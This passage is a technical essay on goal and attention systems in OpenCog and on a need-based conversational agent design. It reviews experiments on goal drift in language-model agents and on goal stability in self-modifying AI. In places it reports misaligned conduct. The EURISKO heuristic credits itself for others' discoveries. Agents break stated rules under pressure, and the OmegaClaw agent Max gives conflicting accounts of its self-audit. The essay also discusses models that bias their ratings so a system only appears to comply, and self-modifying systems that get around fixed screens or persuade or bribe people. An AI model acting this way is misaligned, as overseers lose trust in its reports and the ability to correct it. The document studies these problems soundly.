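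*A General Theory of Intelligence* takes the opposite view of the cost, arguing that always remembering and considering these links is very inefficient, if not impossible, for a system with limited resources. Which view is right depends on the number of subgoals. At the speed Vepstas reported for chat rules, a robot could check 50 subgoals in about a quarter of a second, but checking a store as large as the chat system's before every major action would take far too long.

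Even checks that take little computation depend on accurate numbers. Suppose the robot learned in spring that being in the hall at six serves its goal of company, with a strength of 0.8, because the owner's daughter came home from school then. She leaves for university in September, but in December the database still contains the subgoal, its parent and the 0.8. If the robot checks the chain by rereading the stored strength, the subgoal passes. The robot has to re-evaluate the link using recent evidence, which involves the same lag as in the broken charger example.

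ROCCA's repeated choice of plans has the same limit. Its learning phase took place between the two runs, so if someone had changed the lock during the second run, the agent would have kept choosing among its old plans until its next learning phase.

Recent evidence can also mislead the robot if it never tries anything else. Suppose it meets someone in three of every ten hours it spends beside its charger, but would meet someone in seven of every ten in the kitchen. Each time it re-evaluates the subgoal "stay near the charger", it finds that the subgoal brings some company. It will learn that the kitchen is better only if it sometimes spends an hour there.

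To make stale subgoals easier to find, the designers can record when the robot last re-evaluated each one. They can then remove any that it hasn't re-evaluated for, say, 30 days. The robot should keep the underlying belief when it drops a subgoal. It would then stop asking for the spare cable once the charger works again, but would still know that the cable is worth trying the next time the charger breaks.

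## Sharing out attention among goals and rules

The robot's belief that a spare cable is worth trying helps only if some process retrieves it when the charger breaks. A household robot might hold hundreds of thousands of Atoms and have time to examine only a few dozen before it has to act. OpenCog chooses them with ECAN, which gives every Atom two balances in an internal currency. Short-term importance (STI) influences how much processing an Atom gets, and long-term importance (LTI) influences whether it stays in the computer's working memory. STI is also one of the four factors in a psi-rule's selection weight, so ECAN can change what the robot does without changing its goals or beliefs.

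In their book on CogPrime, Goertzel and colleagues define an Atom's STI as the probability that it will be useful in the near future, and its LTI as the probability that it will be useful eventually. An Atom counts as useful if goals end up rewarding it. Calculating these probabilities accurately would take nearly all of a system's resources. ECAN instead estimates them by moving currency around according to simple rules, which *Patterns of Cognition* (2021) describes as a "crude but cheap approximation" of the best allocation. Goertzel and colleagues list it as an open mathematical problem to prove under what conditions the currency balances match the probabilities they represent.

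### One cycle of ECAN

Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues published the main equations in 2009, in *Economic Attention Networks*. OpenCog's reasoning and learning processes run as programs called MindAgents. When a MindAgent finds an Atom valuable, it sends that Atom a stimulus, which ECAN converts into wages from a central fund. ECAN also charges Atoms rent, which goes back to the fund. For an Atom with an STI of $s_i$, the update is:

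$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \text{rent}_i + \text{wages}_i$$

$$\text{rent}_i = R \times \max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{20\,s_i}{s_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the highest recent STI and $R$ is a constant chosen by the designers. Rent rises with STI and is zero for an Atom at or below one-twentieth of the maximum. In the version that Ikle’ and colleagues tested as a memory, the stimulated Atoms share one pool of wages equally, and the others share a second pool of the same size. If 10 of 1,000 Atoms are stimulated, each of them gets 99 times as much as each of the rest.

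ECAN then spreads STI along Hebbian links, which connect Atoms that tend to hold attention at the same time. The weight $c$ of such a link estimates the chance that one Atom has a lot of attention when the other does. To update it, ECAN expresses each Atom's STI as a fraction of the recent maximum, multiplies the two fractions to get $p$, and sets:

$$c \leftarrow d\,p + (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose a link between "visitor" and "umbrella" has a weight of 0.2, the two Atoms have 100% and 50% of the maximum STI, and the constant $d$ is 0.8. Then $p$ is 0.5 and the weight rises to 0.5. In the next spreading step, "umbrella" receives a larger share of the STI from "visitor", although it has not proved useful to any process. A parameter caps the share of its STI that an Atom can pass on in one cycle. With a cap of 20%, an Atom with an STI of 0.9 could pass on up to 0.18.

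The Atoms with the highest STI make up the attentional focus, which serves as OpenCog's working memory in the psychological sense. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, every cognitive process in the CogPrime design considers STI when choosing Atoms to work on. A rule with little STI may therefore be left out of reasoning and learning as well as selection.

LTI has its own wages and rent, and a forgetting process removes the Atoms with the least LTI. Goertzel and colleagues want forgetting to depend partly on how easily the system could work out the same knowledge again. The system can safely forget "dogs are cute" if it still stores "dogs are animals" and "animals are cute". The robot could not work out this way that a spare cable exists, so its designers would want to save that belief to disk before the process removes it.

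The total amount of STI stays fixed unless ECAN's controller adds or removes some, so giving one Atom more attention leaves less for the others.

### Goals that pay for service

In CogPrime's design, goals supply rewards in units that Goertzel and colleagues call "juju". A goal gives a MindAgent some juju and instructions for dividing it between STI and LTI. If having the right Atoms processed immediately is worth 25 times as much to a goal as having them processed 20,000 cycles later, the goal should spend 25 times as much on STI as on LTI. Goals also compete for the same Atoms. If one goal has put all its currency into the STI of certain Atoms, another may do better to spend its currency on their LTI.

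The book's chapter on economic goal and action selection adds "requests for service", which are promises of payment that the holder can later redeem for real currency. A goal can promise more in total than it owns, as long as it doesn't pay out more than it owns. Suppose the energy goal holds 10 units. It can promise them to the subgoal "get to the dock", which can promise them in turn to the action of driving there. The energy goal can also promise the same 10 units to "ask for the spare cable", because it needs only one of the two to succeed. The first to redeem its promise gets the units, and the goal withdraws the other promise.

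An inspector could follow such promises from a top-level goal down to an action, but could not trace the currency once it reaches an Atom, because many processes can pay into the same STI balance and the design doesn't record which ones did. An owner can see that the charging rule holds 0.05 but not which goal or process put it there. Goertzel and colleagues considered allowing refunds, so that a MindAgent that had paid in January to keep an Atom for a year could get some of the currency back in June. They decided against it because the accounting would take too much computation.

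The payments may also reward Atoms for any use, whether or not it helps OpenCog achieve its goals. ferrouswheel's *Economic Attention Allocation* specified wages for Atoms used in tasks that lead OpenCog to achieve its goals, and marked the work as implemented. But in the book's account of the software, MindAgents send a stimulus to Atoms whenever they use them, on the assumption that an Atom in use now will probably be useful again soon.

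Under that assumption, a rule can gain attention by failing. When the robot's charger broke, 20 failed attempts lowered the charging rule's strength from 0.9 to 0.75. If those attempts also doubled the rule's STI from 0.2 to 0.4, its selection weight would rise from 0.072 to 0.12, and the robot would become more likely to go to the broken charger.

### How the visitor comes to win

The opposite can happen when the charger works. When the visitor first arrived, the robot still chose its charger two times in three. If the visitor keeps talking, the processes that handle faces and speech keep stimulating the visitor rule, while hardly anything uses the charging rule.

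If the designers set $R$ to 0.04, the visitor rule needs wages of about 0.06 per cycle to keep its STI at 0.9. The charging rule earns almost nothing and pays 0.03 in rent in the first cycle, then a little less each cycle, so its STI drops from 0.2 to about 0.05 after ten cycles. If a cycle takes a second, the battery reading barely changes over those ten seconds.

| Rule | Context × strength × urge | STI before | Weight before | STI after | Weight after |
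|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to charger | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Follow visitor | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.9 | 0.036 |

The robot now follows the visitor two times out of three. Its goals, their weights, its urges and the strength of both rules have not changed.

Even with a flat battery, the robot would still follow the visitor slightly more than half the time. The energy urge would be at its maximum of 0.7, but the charging rule's weight would be only 0.0315.

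It makes sense for the robot to process faces and speech first while a visitor is in the room, but the visit is a poor reason to discount the robot's need for power. The urge already measures that need, and ECAN has multiplied the measurement by a number that mostly reflects what the robot has been doing lately.

As its urge grew, the energy goal could counter the decline by giving the charging rule more currency, provided the goal had enough and some process acted on its behalf. How quickly attention would then move is uncertain. In tests on small networks, Goertzel and colleagues found that a method from information geometry, the mathematical study of spaces of probability distributions, could "vastly improve" ECAN's ability to shift attention from current preoccupations to desired ones. This suggests that ECAN's ordinary equations shift attention rather badly. The simplest versions of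 the information-geometric method needed too much computation for large-scale tests.

### Two experiments with inference

OpenCog's developers tested ECAN mainly as a guide for PLN, the reasoning system, which must choose among a great many possible inferences at every step. *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on two standard problems from research on Markov logic networks, another method of reasoning under uncertainty.

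One of these problems is to estimate how likely several people are to get cancer, given facts about smoking and friendship. PLN gave probabilities of 0.62 for Edward, 0.50 for Anna, and 0.45 each for Bob and Frank. The published figures for the Markov method were 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45. The other problem is to sort research papers into categories, and its full version has 430,000 pieces of evidence. Human raters agree on 72% of the papers, and simple statistical methods reach 66%, but the paper gives no score for PLN. Harrigan and colleagues concluded that ECAN was "not of much use" on either problem in its standard form. They suspected that it would help if the problems contained a lot of irrelevant information.

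*Controlling Combinatorial Explosion in Inference via Synergy with Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2016) tested this idea on the smoking problem. The experimenters added varying numbers of random smokers, each with five random associates. PLN took five inference steps per cycle and favoured starting points with high STI. It raised the STI of surprising conclusions, and ECAN spread some of the increase to related Atoms. A conclusion such as "Bob smokes" counted as surprising if Bob smoked much more than the average person in the database.

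As the noise increased, the number of cycles PLN needed to reach the right conclusions with ECAN, averaged over 100 runs, stayed in about the same range. Without ECAN, PLN failed to find the right conclusions once there was an appreciable amount of noise, because it spent its time on random possibilities.

This is fairly good evidence that ECAN can keep a reasoner from getting lost, though the experimenters call the problem they tested a toy problem. They also had to change ECAN to get this result. The fixed STI threshold sometimes let too many Atoms into the attentional focus, so they capped the focus at 30 Atoms. They adjusted rent in every cycle to match wages because the old settings had made the system behave erratically.

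Neither experiment measured whether attention stayed with a system's goals. The experiments included no demands, urges or competing top-level goals, and success meant reaching the right conclusions about smoking and cancer or about research papers.

The rewards were also based on things other than goal achievement. The 2009 scheme rewards Atoms according to how much an inference step increases the confidence of what the system knows, and the 2016 experiment rewarded surprise. Surprise worked well there because the added people were unremarkable. In a house, the robot depends every day on the fact that docking charges the battery nine times in ten. That fact is unsurprising, so a system that rewarded surprise would give it less attention than a visitor's new hat.

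### Picking one rule out of 200,000

The 2016 experiment involved one small problem and allowed 30 Atoms into the focus. The robot's chat system needed to allocate attention on a much larger scale, because its almost 200,000 rules took 15 minutes to evaluate.

In June 2016, Geisweiller suggested that ECAN could narrow down the rules. He expected rules to enter the attentional focus through Hebbian or semantic links to the current situation. Vepstas doubted that ECAN could tell the right rule from thousands of similar ones, and nobody in the discussion answered him.

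Each of them had a point. A new rule has received no STI for being used, so its own history cannot bring it into the focus. But when someone says "I am an astronaut", the language system could stimulate the Atoms for those words, and ECAN could pass STI from the words to the rules that contain them. If each word can pass on 0.18 STI and "I" appears in 20,000 rules, each of those rules gets 0.000009 from it. If "astronaut" appears in only ten, each gets 0.018, so a rule containing both words would get nearly all of this STI from "astronaut".

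Goertzel proposed that the system first check whichever part of a rule's context is least often true. Similarly, someone searching a large collection for documents about "Belayneh", "Hong Kong" and "software" should start with "Belayneh", because few documents contain it, and then look for the other terms among those few. Goertzel added that the rarest condition may be slow to check, and that ideally the system would record how long each search took.

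For exact matches, the chat system's existing lookup of rules by sentence is better than ECAN, because it can't miss the right rule just because that rule has been allocated little attention. ECAN is more useful when many rules match and the system must choose which to consider first, or when the relevant context is vaguer than a sentence, such as the mood of a conversation. The developers' exchange contains no test of either case.

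### Credit for work that others did

Researchers had been letting programs assign internal credit to rules for decades before this exchange, and some rules prospered without contributing anything.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discover new concepts, and gave each heuristic a number for its worth. It could also write new heuristics and change existing ones. Lenat reported that one heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. He found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Ordinary safeguards were of little use because the heuristics could modify those too, so he eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

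John Holland's classifier systems, which he developed from the 1970s onwards, contain large populations of condition-and-action rules. Rules bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the rules that set up the conditions for it. When a reward arrives from outside, it goes to the rules active at that moment. Payments thus pass backwards along a chain of rules, so an early rule can be rewarded for a success that comes much later. But a rule that happens to be active alongside a useful one can receive part of its payment.

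Rules that apply too broadly also do well in such a system. Suppose "wait in the hall" brings the household robot a reward of 10 in the evening and nothing in the afternoon, and the robot waits there equally often at both times. The rule's average reward is 5, so in the afternoon it outbids "sit with the owner", which reliably brings 3. In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that judges rules by how accurately they predict their reward instead of by how much reward they bring. "Wait in the hall" predicts 5 but always brings 10 or 0, so XCS would replace it with a version that applies only in the evening.

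Eric Baum's Hayek, from the late 1990s, was an economy of small programs that learned to solve problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks. Baum named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek and built it on two rules: everything had an owner, and no transaction could create or destroy money. The programs bid in an auction for control of the whole problem. The winner paid the previous owner, acted, collected any reward from outside, and sold control in the next auction.

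On the household robot, a program that asks someone to open the door might buy control for 2 units. Control is worth more once the door is open, so a docking program buys it for 6 and earns 10 when the battery charges. A third program that only switches on the light on the dock would have to pay 6 for control and could resell it for no more than 6, since the light brings the robot no closer to being charged. It would make no profit, and would take a loss if acting costs anything.

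### Which remedies would work for ECAN

The designers can protect code as Lenat did, by letting only ECAN write STI values and preventing rules from changing the program that awards their wages. This would stop a rule from crediting itself, but "umbrella" could still gain attention through its link to "visitor", because that transfer follows ECAN's own equations.

Wilson's remedy fits psi-rules well, since each already has a strength that predicts how often it will succeed. The designers could pay wages only when the goal's reading improves after an action. The broken charger would then receive no wages, however often the robot visited it. Some undeserved credit would remain, because a light that is always on when charging works would look useful. Goertzel and colleagues discuss this problem with the example of roosters, which crow shortly before sunrise. They answer that a system that believes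 crowing makes the sun rise may get a rooster to crow, find that the sun doesn't rise, and drop the belief. This experiment is harmless, but testing some of the beliefs a household robot might form could do harm.

ECAN already follows Baum's rule about money by conserving its currency. Conservation stops the total from growing but does not determine who receives the currency, and the visitor rule took over in a system that conserved it. Baum's rule about ownership is harder to adopt because Hayek sells control of the problem to one program at a time, whereas OpenCog's processes use the same Atoms at once. Without a record of who paid, nobody can claim a share of what an Atom later earns.

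The CogPrime book describes a partial substitute called the System Activity Table. It would log which Atoms each MindAgent used in every cycle and how far each important goal was achieved. The system could then search the log for patterns. Goertzel and colleagues expect this to make attention allocation highly accurate but to require considerable computation. For a robot with three demands and a few dozen movement rules, the log might be small enough to keep. The owner could also use it to find out which process had kept the visitor rule's STI at 0.9.

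The designers could also remove attention from the final choice. ECAN would shortlist rules, and the selector would compare them by context, strength and urge alone. For this to be safe, the shortlist must always include the best available rule for every demand that is outside its range, whatever that rule's STI. The robot would then go to its charger nine times in ten, no matter how long the visitor talked.

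## Giving explicit goals to an agent built on a language model

Unlike the household robot, whose rules end in movements such as driving to a charger, a conversational agent acts mainly by producing text. Most such agents use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing to predict what comes next, both to decide what to say and to word it. In Mikeda and Goertzel's 2026 design, needs stored as numbers determine which kind of reply the agent chooses before the software produces the wording. The language model still supplies some of the material for that choice, so an owner who can read every need and weight may misjudge what the agent will say.

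### Needs and actions for a conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel list seven needs: competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Affinity concerns the quality of contact with this particular user, legitimacy covers ethical and safety limits, and nurturing means care for the user. The agent tries to keep each need within a target band, so it has no reason to keep comforting a user who feels fine.

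The urge for each need depends on its distance from the target:

$$u_i = \omega_i\,\phi(t_i - n_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the target, $\omega_i$ is the weight, and $\phi$ is a curve that can stay low for small gaps and then climb steeply. Mikeda and Goertzel call $n_i$ a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if $n_i$ is the current level of satisfaction, because otherwise the urge would shrink as the deficit grew.

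Six modulators affect how the agent thinks and speaks. Arousal, resolution level and focus come from Psi theory. Valence sets the tone, dominance determines whether the agent tends to approach or avoid, and exteroception divides its attention between the user and its own reflections. The agent calculates all six before it interprets the situation, so it can take the same remark differently depending on the state of its needs.

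The agent then chooses a typed action, such as Clarify, Empathize, SetBoundary or StaySilent, before generating any text. An owner who asks why the agent said something can look up the action type and the needs behind it. StaySilent is a separate type because a meditation companion may often do best to say nothing, and the log should distinguish deliberate silence from a crash.

### One turn in ten stages

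Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate the cycle with a student who opens a session in distress:

1. *Perception* picks out the signs of distress and recalls recent sessions.
2. *Need estimation* raises the urges for nurturing, affinity and competence.
3. *Modulation* raises arousal and resolution level and turns attention outward.
4. *Feeling* gives this state a readable label, "concern".
5. *Appraisal* tags the situation as distress and as an opening for emotional support.
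6. *Candidate generation* lists possible actions, including Empathize, GuideBreath and StaySilent.
7. *Scoring and selection* picks one.
8. *Execution* carries it out and produces any text.
9. *Outcome evaluation* compares the change in needs with the change the agent expected, and adjusts its habits.
10. *Blending* limits how far the agent's whole state moves in one turn.

The seventh stage combines a fast path, which responds to the most pressing need, with a slow path, which weighs each candidate action against all the goals. For the distressed student, the fast path favours Empathize and the slow path favours Empathize followed by a breathing exercise. Urgency is moderate, so the agent chooses the longer action.

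A research assistant can use the same cycle with different weights. When a user asks for a summary of the literature on sleep and memory, the breadth of the request sharply raises the assistant's urge to reduce uncertainty. The assistant asks a clarifying question before it starts a long search, because asking reduces uncertainty more than guessing would.

### OmegaClaw

The design needs host software to run the loop, provide tools and store lasting memory, and Mikeda and Goertzel cite OmegaClaw for this role. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes it as OpenClaw, a kind of agent that uses a language model to operate a computer, rebuilt in MeTTa. Patrick Hammer of SingularityNET wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developer guide, lists three tiers of memory: working memory, long-term memory and the AtomSpace.

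Its first agent, Max Botnick, runs on SingularityNET's internal chat server. Ordinary language models handle its dialogue, with what Goertzel calls a thin but real layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. He lists sophisticated control of inference and the creation of new concepts among the parts still missing. His account mentions no needs, urges or modulators.

People already talk to the host, but the motivational layer is still a proposal. Mikeda and Goertzel recommend building it in steps, starting with the stored state and the turn loop and adding learning last. Their two example agents are worked out only on paper, with no transcripts or measurements.

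### Whether an objection can veto an action

Because the scoring formula is explicit, we can test it by hand:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \left(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\right)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \bigl(1 - D_{ik}(a)\bigr)$$

For each goal $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, the $C$ values rate how well the action does on $p_i$ considerations, and the $D$ values rate the objections to it. The root turns the ratings into a geometric mean, which penalises uneven ratings. An action rated 0.9 and 0.1 on two considerations gets 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

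Mikeda and Goertzel claim that the last product gives strong objections "veto-like force", especially those about legitimacy or safety. Suppose a user frightened about a medical test begs the agent to tell her the result will be harmless. The agent's goals are nurturing, weighted 0.6, and legitimacy, weighted 0.4.

Action A is to promise her that the result will be fine. It scores 0.9 on nurturing, but the agent has no grounds for the promise, so it meets a full objection under legitimacy. Its total is 0.54 + 0 = 0.54. Action B is to admit that nobody knows yet and offer to help her ring the clinic. It scores 0.5 on both goals and meets no objection, but its total is only 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, so the agent chooses Action A.

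The formula multiplies within each goal and then adds across goals, so the objection reduced the promise's score for legitimacy to zero but did not change its score for nurturing. Raising the weight on legitimacy to 0.45 would lower the promise's total to 0.495, just below B's, but a promise worth 1.0 on nurturing would still beat B with 0.55. A longer list of goals weakens the objection further. The example companion has eight goals, and if they all had equal weights, a full objection under legitimacy alone could lower an action's total by at most 0.125.

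An objection vetoes a candidate only if the agent enters it under every goal, in which case the promise would score zero. It is simpler to check legitimacy before scoring and delete any candidate that fails, much as a psi-rule drops out of selection when its context evaluates to zero.

However, a strict veto makes false objections more harmful. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "over-rejection", in which an agent assigned to verify results rejects correct ones because it gives its own role too much weight. Such a checker could delete every candidate except StaySilent and leave a frightened user without an answer.

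The fast path can also weaken the veto. The agent blends the two paths' preferences, giving the fast path a share $\lambda$:

$$\lambda = \sigma(\alpha \cdot \text{urgency} + \beta \cdot \text{arousal} - \gamma \cdot \text{resolution need})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The resolution need rises with ambiguity, uncertainty and risks to legitimacy, so a risk that the agent recognises shifts weight to the slow path. But suppose the three constants are all 1, urgency is 0.9, arousal is 0.8 and the resolution need is at its maximum of 1. The fast path's share is then 0.67. If the fast path scores the promise at 0.8 and the honest answer at 0.2, and the slow path scores the promise at 0 and the honest answer at 1, the blend still favours the promise by 0.53 to 0.47. With $\gamma$ at 2, the blend favours the honest answer by 0.66 to 0.34. Deleting forbidden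 candidates before either path scores them would remove the dependence on $\gamma$.

### Where the language model enters

Mikeda and Goertzel give the language model one explicit job before the agent chooses an action: helping to extend the list of candidate actions. Stored schemas, memory and PLN's backward chaining add others. The goals can rank only the actions on that list. If ringing the clinic isn't on it, the agent won't offer to do so, even with a high weight on legitimacy.

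The design doesn't specify which program reads the user's message or supplies the $C$ and $D$ ratings. A language model is the obvious choice because both jobs require recognising distress, ambiguity or a conflict of values in ordinary prose. It would then strongly influence the result. If it missed the objection to the promise and rated the promise 0.5 on legitimacy, the score would rise from 0.54 to 0.74 even though every goal and weight stayed the same. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not yet formalised legitimacy adequately and that their set of situation tags is only a first version.

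After the agent chooses a typed action, the language model has to turn it into sentences. Suppose a user complains about his manager and the agent selects Empathize. The log would contain the same action whether the model wrote that this sounds like a hard week or that the manager is obviously jealous and the user should resign.

The outcome stage could then reinforce the worse reply. If the user is delighted to hear that his manager is jealous, the agent may record a gain in affinity and strengthen its habit of empathising in similar conversations. The designers can store the text with the action and check it for unsupported claims before sending it. The check would probably need a language model too, but it could use one that didn't write the reply.

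### Experiments on goals stated in instructions

Researchers have tested whether language-model agents keep to a goal, usually one written in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with its input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The agents then received news and emails that encouraged them to pursue the other goal without ordering them to.

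The drift score measures how far the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal drops under pressure. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plainly worded profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with an emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one significantly reduced drift in every case.

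Agents drifted more when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest condition it failed to sell some of those it already held.

To find the cause of the drift, the experimenters replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that the agents drifted more from copying the pattern of their past behaviour than from losing track of an instruction given much earlier. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

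Newer models resist simple pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. It then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

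In another test, they let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, so reading the system prompt would not have revealed which goal the agent was pursuing.

A model's training can also work against its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another, along with code comments that favoured the opposing value. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security. The effect varied by model, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted from a privacy rule under pressure.

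Agents that run for a long time also lose instructions when software summarises their history to make room. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. No model broke a rule while the full rule was in its context, but after one summary the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. Summarising weakened rules specific to an organisation far more than safety norms that the models had learned in training.

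In the most recent study, *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents did much longer work, building browser games from scratch with about 1,000 model calls per game and several rounds of summarising. A language model judged that between 96% and 100% of the operations sampled from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3 still served the task. Most of Kimi K3's lapses were failures to follow instructions about how to work, such as writing code when asked only to plan. However, the agents were not deliberately pushed towards a different goal.

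These percentages cannot be compared, since one is based on money, another on broken rules and a third on a model's judgement. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing has no general criterion for goal drift. The results suggest that strong recent agents seldom stray from a single clear task, and have more difficulty when their history, their training or a careless summary works against the instruction.

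### Moving the goals out of the prompt

Mikeda and Goertzel's design stores the needs and weights in separate variables outside the conversation, so summarizing the conversation cannot delete them. Chen found that copying the rule back into the conversation after each summary reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The conversational design would need the same precaution wherever it passes a rule to the language model as text.

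Changing a goal should also be easier. If the owner raises the weight on legitimacy, the next score uses the new weight, whatever the agent did in the previous 15 turns. In the trading experiment, by contrast, the language model had to detect the new instruction and prioritize it over its own history.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this arrangement. It uses a game-playing agent in which ordinary code stores a plan and the language model can only make proposals. The agent never abandoned its plan with the plan store on, but its abandonment score rose from 0 to 1 with the store off.

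That evidence is weaker than it looks. With the store off, the code scored the agent against the plan the full system would have made but never showed the agent that plan, so failing to follow it did not necessarily mean abandoning the goal. The comparison also used only one game, and only two of the three runs without the store gave a usable score. The agent completed no level in any of Arjmandi's 52 runs. The comparison shows that code can keep an agent following a plan, but not whether this helps the agent achieve anything.

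None of these experiments tested an agent with needs, modulators and a weighted score, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often such an agent would drift. They do indicate that drift could appear in what the language model suggests and how it rates those suggestions. A model that has read 30 comforting replies might keep suggesting comfort, and one that has read an hour of complaints about blunt answers might start rating honesty as unkind. The weights on nurturing and legitimacy would stay the same while the ratings they multiply changed.

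The designers could reduce this risk by having the language model rate each action from a short description of the situation instead of the full transcript. If agents tend to copy their own past behaviour, the shorter text would give the model less of it to copy. But the description might leave out something important from earlier in the conversation, such as the user's request not to be comforted.

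### A system that only appears to comply

The simulated compliance that Mikeda and Goertzel worry about could enter their design through the ratings. Suppose the language model has learned in training to favour replies that keep people talking. It could rate those replies 0.9 on nurturing and a reply that ends the conversation 0.3. The formula would then select a reply that keeps the person talking, and the log would record nurturing as the motive.

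The auditable records proposed as a remedy would reveal when an agent ignored its own scores, but not when its ratings were biased, because the arithmetic in the log would still be correct. To detect bias, an auditor would have to rate some of the same situations independently and look for a consistent difference between the two sets of ratings.

Asking an agent to state its goal sometimes helps reveal whether it has drifted. When Arike and colleagues asked their trading agents to state their goals at the end, the agents that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong goal. But nothing in that experiment gave the agents a reason to hide their drift.

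Max, the OmegaClaw agent, failed at a small self-check. Hammer asked it to audit its beliefs about itself, and it recorded seven as honestly as it could. By its own account, it found none of them inflated until a colleague challenged them. It gave conflicting counts of the inflated beliefs, first reporting five that only the challenge exposed and later crediting the colleague with catching two. In the conversational design, such beliefs would be part of the self-model that feeds into every stage from modulation to scoring.

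Goertzel writes that Max then changed its own code in response. A few days later, Max told him that it had built scheduled audits to compare beliefs across contexts, but they were not yet running in its continuous loop. Someone who found the audit code among its files could easily have concluded that the audits were already running.

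## Keeping the goals stable while the system changes itself

According to Goertzel, Max, the OmegaClaw agent, changed its own code to correct the mathematics of its honesty module. A household robot built on Hyperon could also change its own code, because Hyperon keeps programs in the same AtomSpace as goals. The robot could benefit its owner by writing itself a better route planner, but rewriting the program that measures company would change the meaning of the company goal without changing its wording.

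Since 2014, Goertzel has worked on several ways to let a system improve itself without losing its goals. These methods differ in what they compare the new goals with, which largely determines how far the goals can change.

### Screening changes against the original goals

GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) is a layer around another AGI system. The inner system can redesign itself to become more intelligent, while the layer checks changes against the system's initial goals. Goertzel's (2014) design also includes a powerful but narrow AI program that estimates probabilities. He argues informally that a system built this way may keep its initial goals through radical improvement, and he aims for one that is "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

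For the household robot, the estimator would have to predict how well the robot would keep people company after a change such as adopting a new planner. Because each change is measured against the original goal, small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. If the 50th change would leave the robot much less inclined to keep people company than it was on its first day, an accurate screen would reject that change, even if it had little effect by itself.

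The estimator will sometimes be wrong, though. If the robot comes up with ten harmful changes a day and the screen passes one in 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one gets through within a year is about 97%. A later screening might catch and reverse most such mistakes, but not one that disabled the screen. The estimates also get harder as the system improves, because the estimator has to predict the behaviour of a system more intelligent than any it has evidence about.

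A screen protects the goals only while the system can't alter the screen. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that immutable parts will work for AGI at or above the human level. He expects the adaptable parts of a system to find ways around the fixed ones, and thinks the system could also persuade or bribe people to change the fixed parts. He thinks appointing a second AI as guardian doesn't solve the problem, because the guardian needs good motives too.

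### Making each change smaller than the last

Goertzel's alternative is to give the system metagoals, which are goals about how it manages its other goals. The system spends most of its time on its ordinary goals and some of it choosing self-modifications that satisfy the metagoal. His simplest metagoal for keeping goals stable is:

$$d(G(t+N),\,G(t)) < c\; d(G(t),\,G(t-N))$$

Here $G(t)$ is the set of goals at time $t$, $N$ is a length of time, $d$ measures how different two sets of goals are, and $c$ is a constant below 1. Each change in the goals must be at most $c$ times as large as the previous one.

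If the robot's goals change by 0.10 in the first week and $c$ is 0.9, they can change by at most 0.09 in the second week, 0.081 in the third, and so on. The changes add up to at most 0.10/(1 − 0.9), or 1.0. If $c$ were 0.5, the limit would be 0.2. After the first step, the condition doesn't refer to the original goals, so a robot whose goals change a lot in the first week can end up with goals far from the original ones while still meeting the condition.

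Taken literally, the condition is also impossible to meet if a robot's goals didn't change last week, since no distance is less than zero. If the designers replace "less than" with "at most", one week without change rules out any later change. Goertzel intends the condition to hold on average, and expects random events to keep changing the goals slightly. He compares the result to a damped oscillator that random kicks keep in slight motion.

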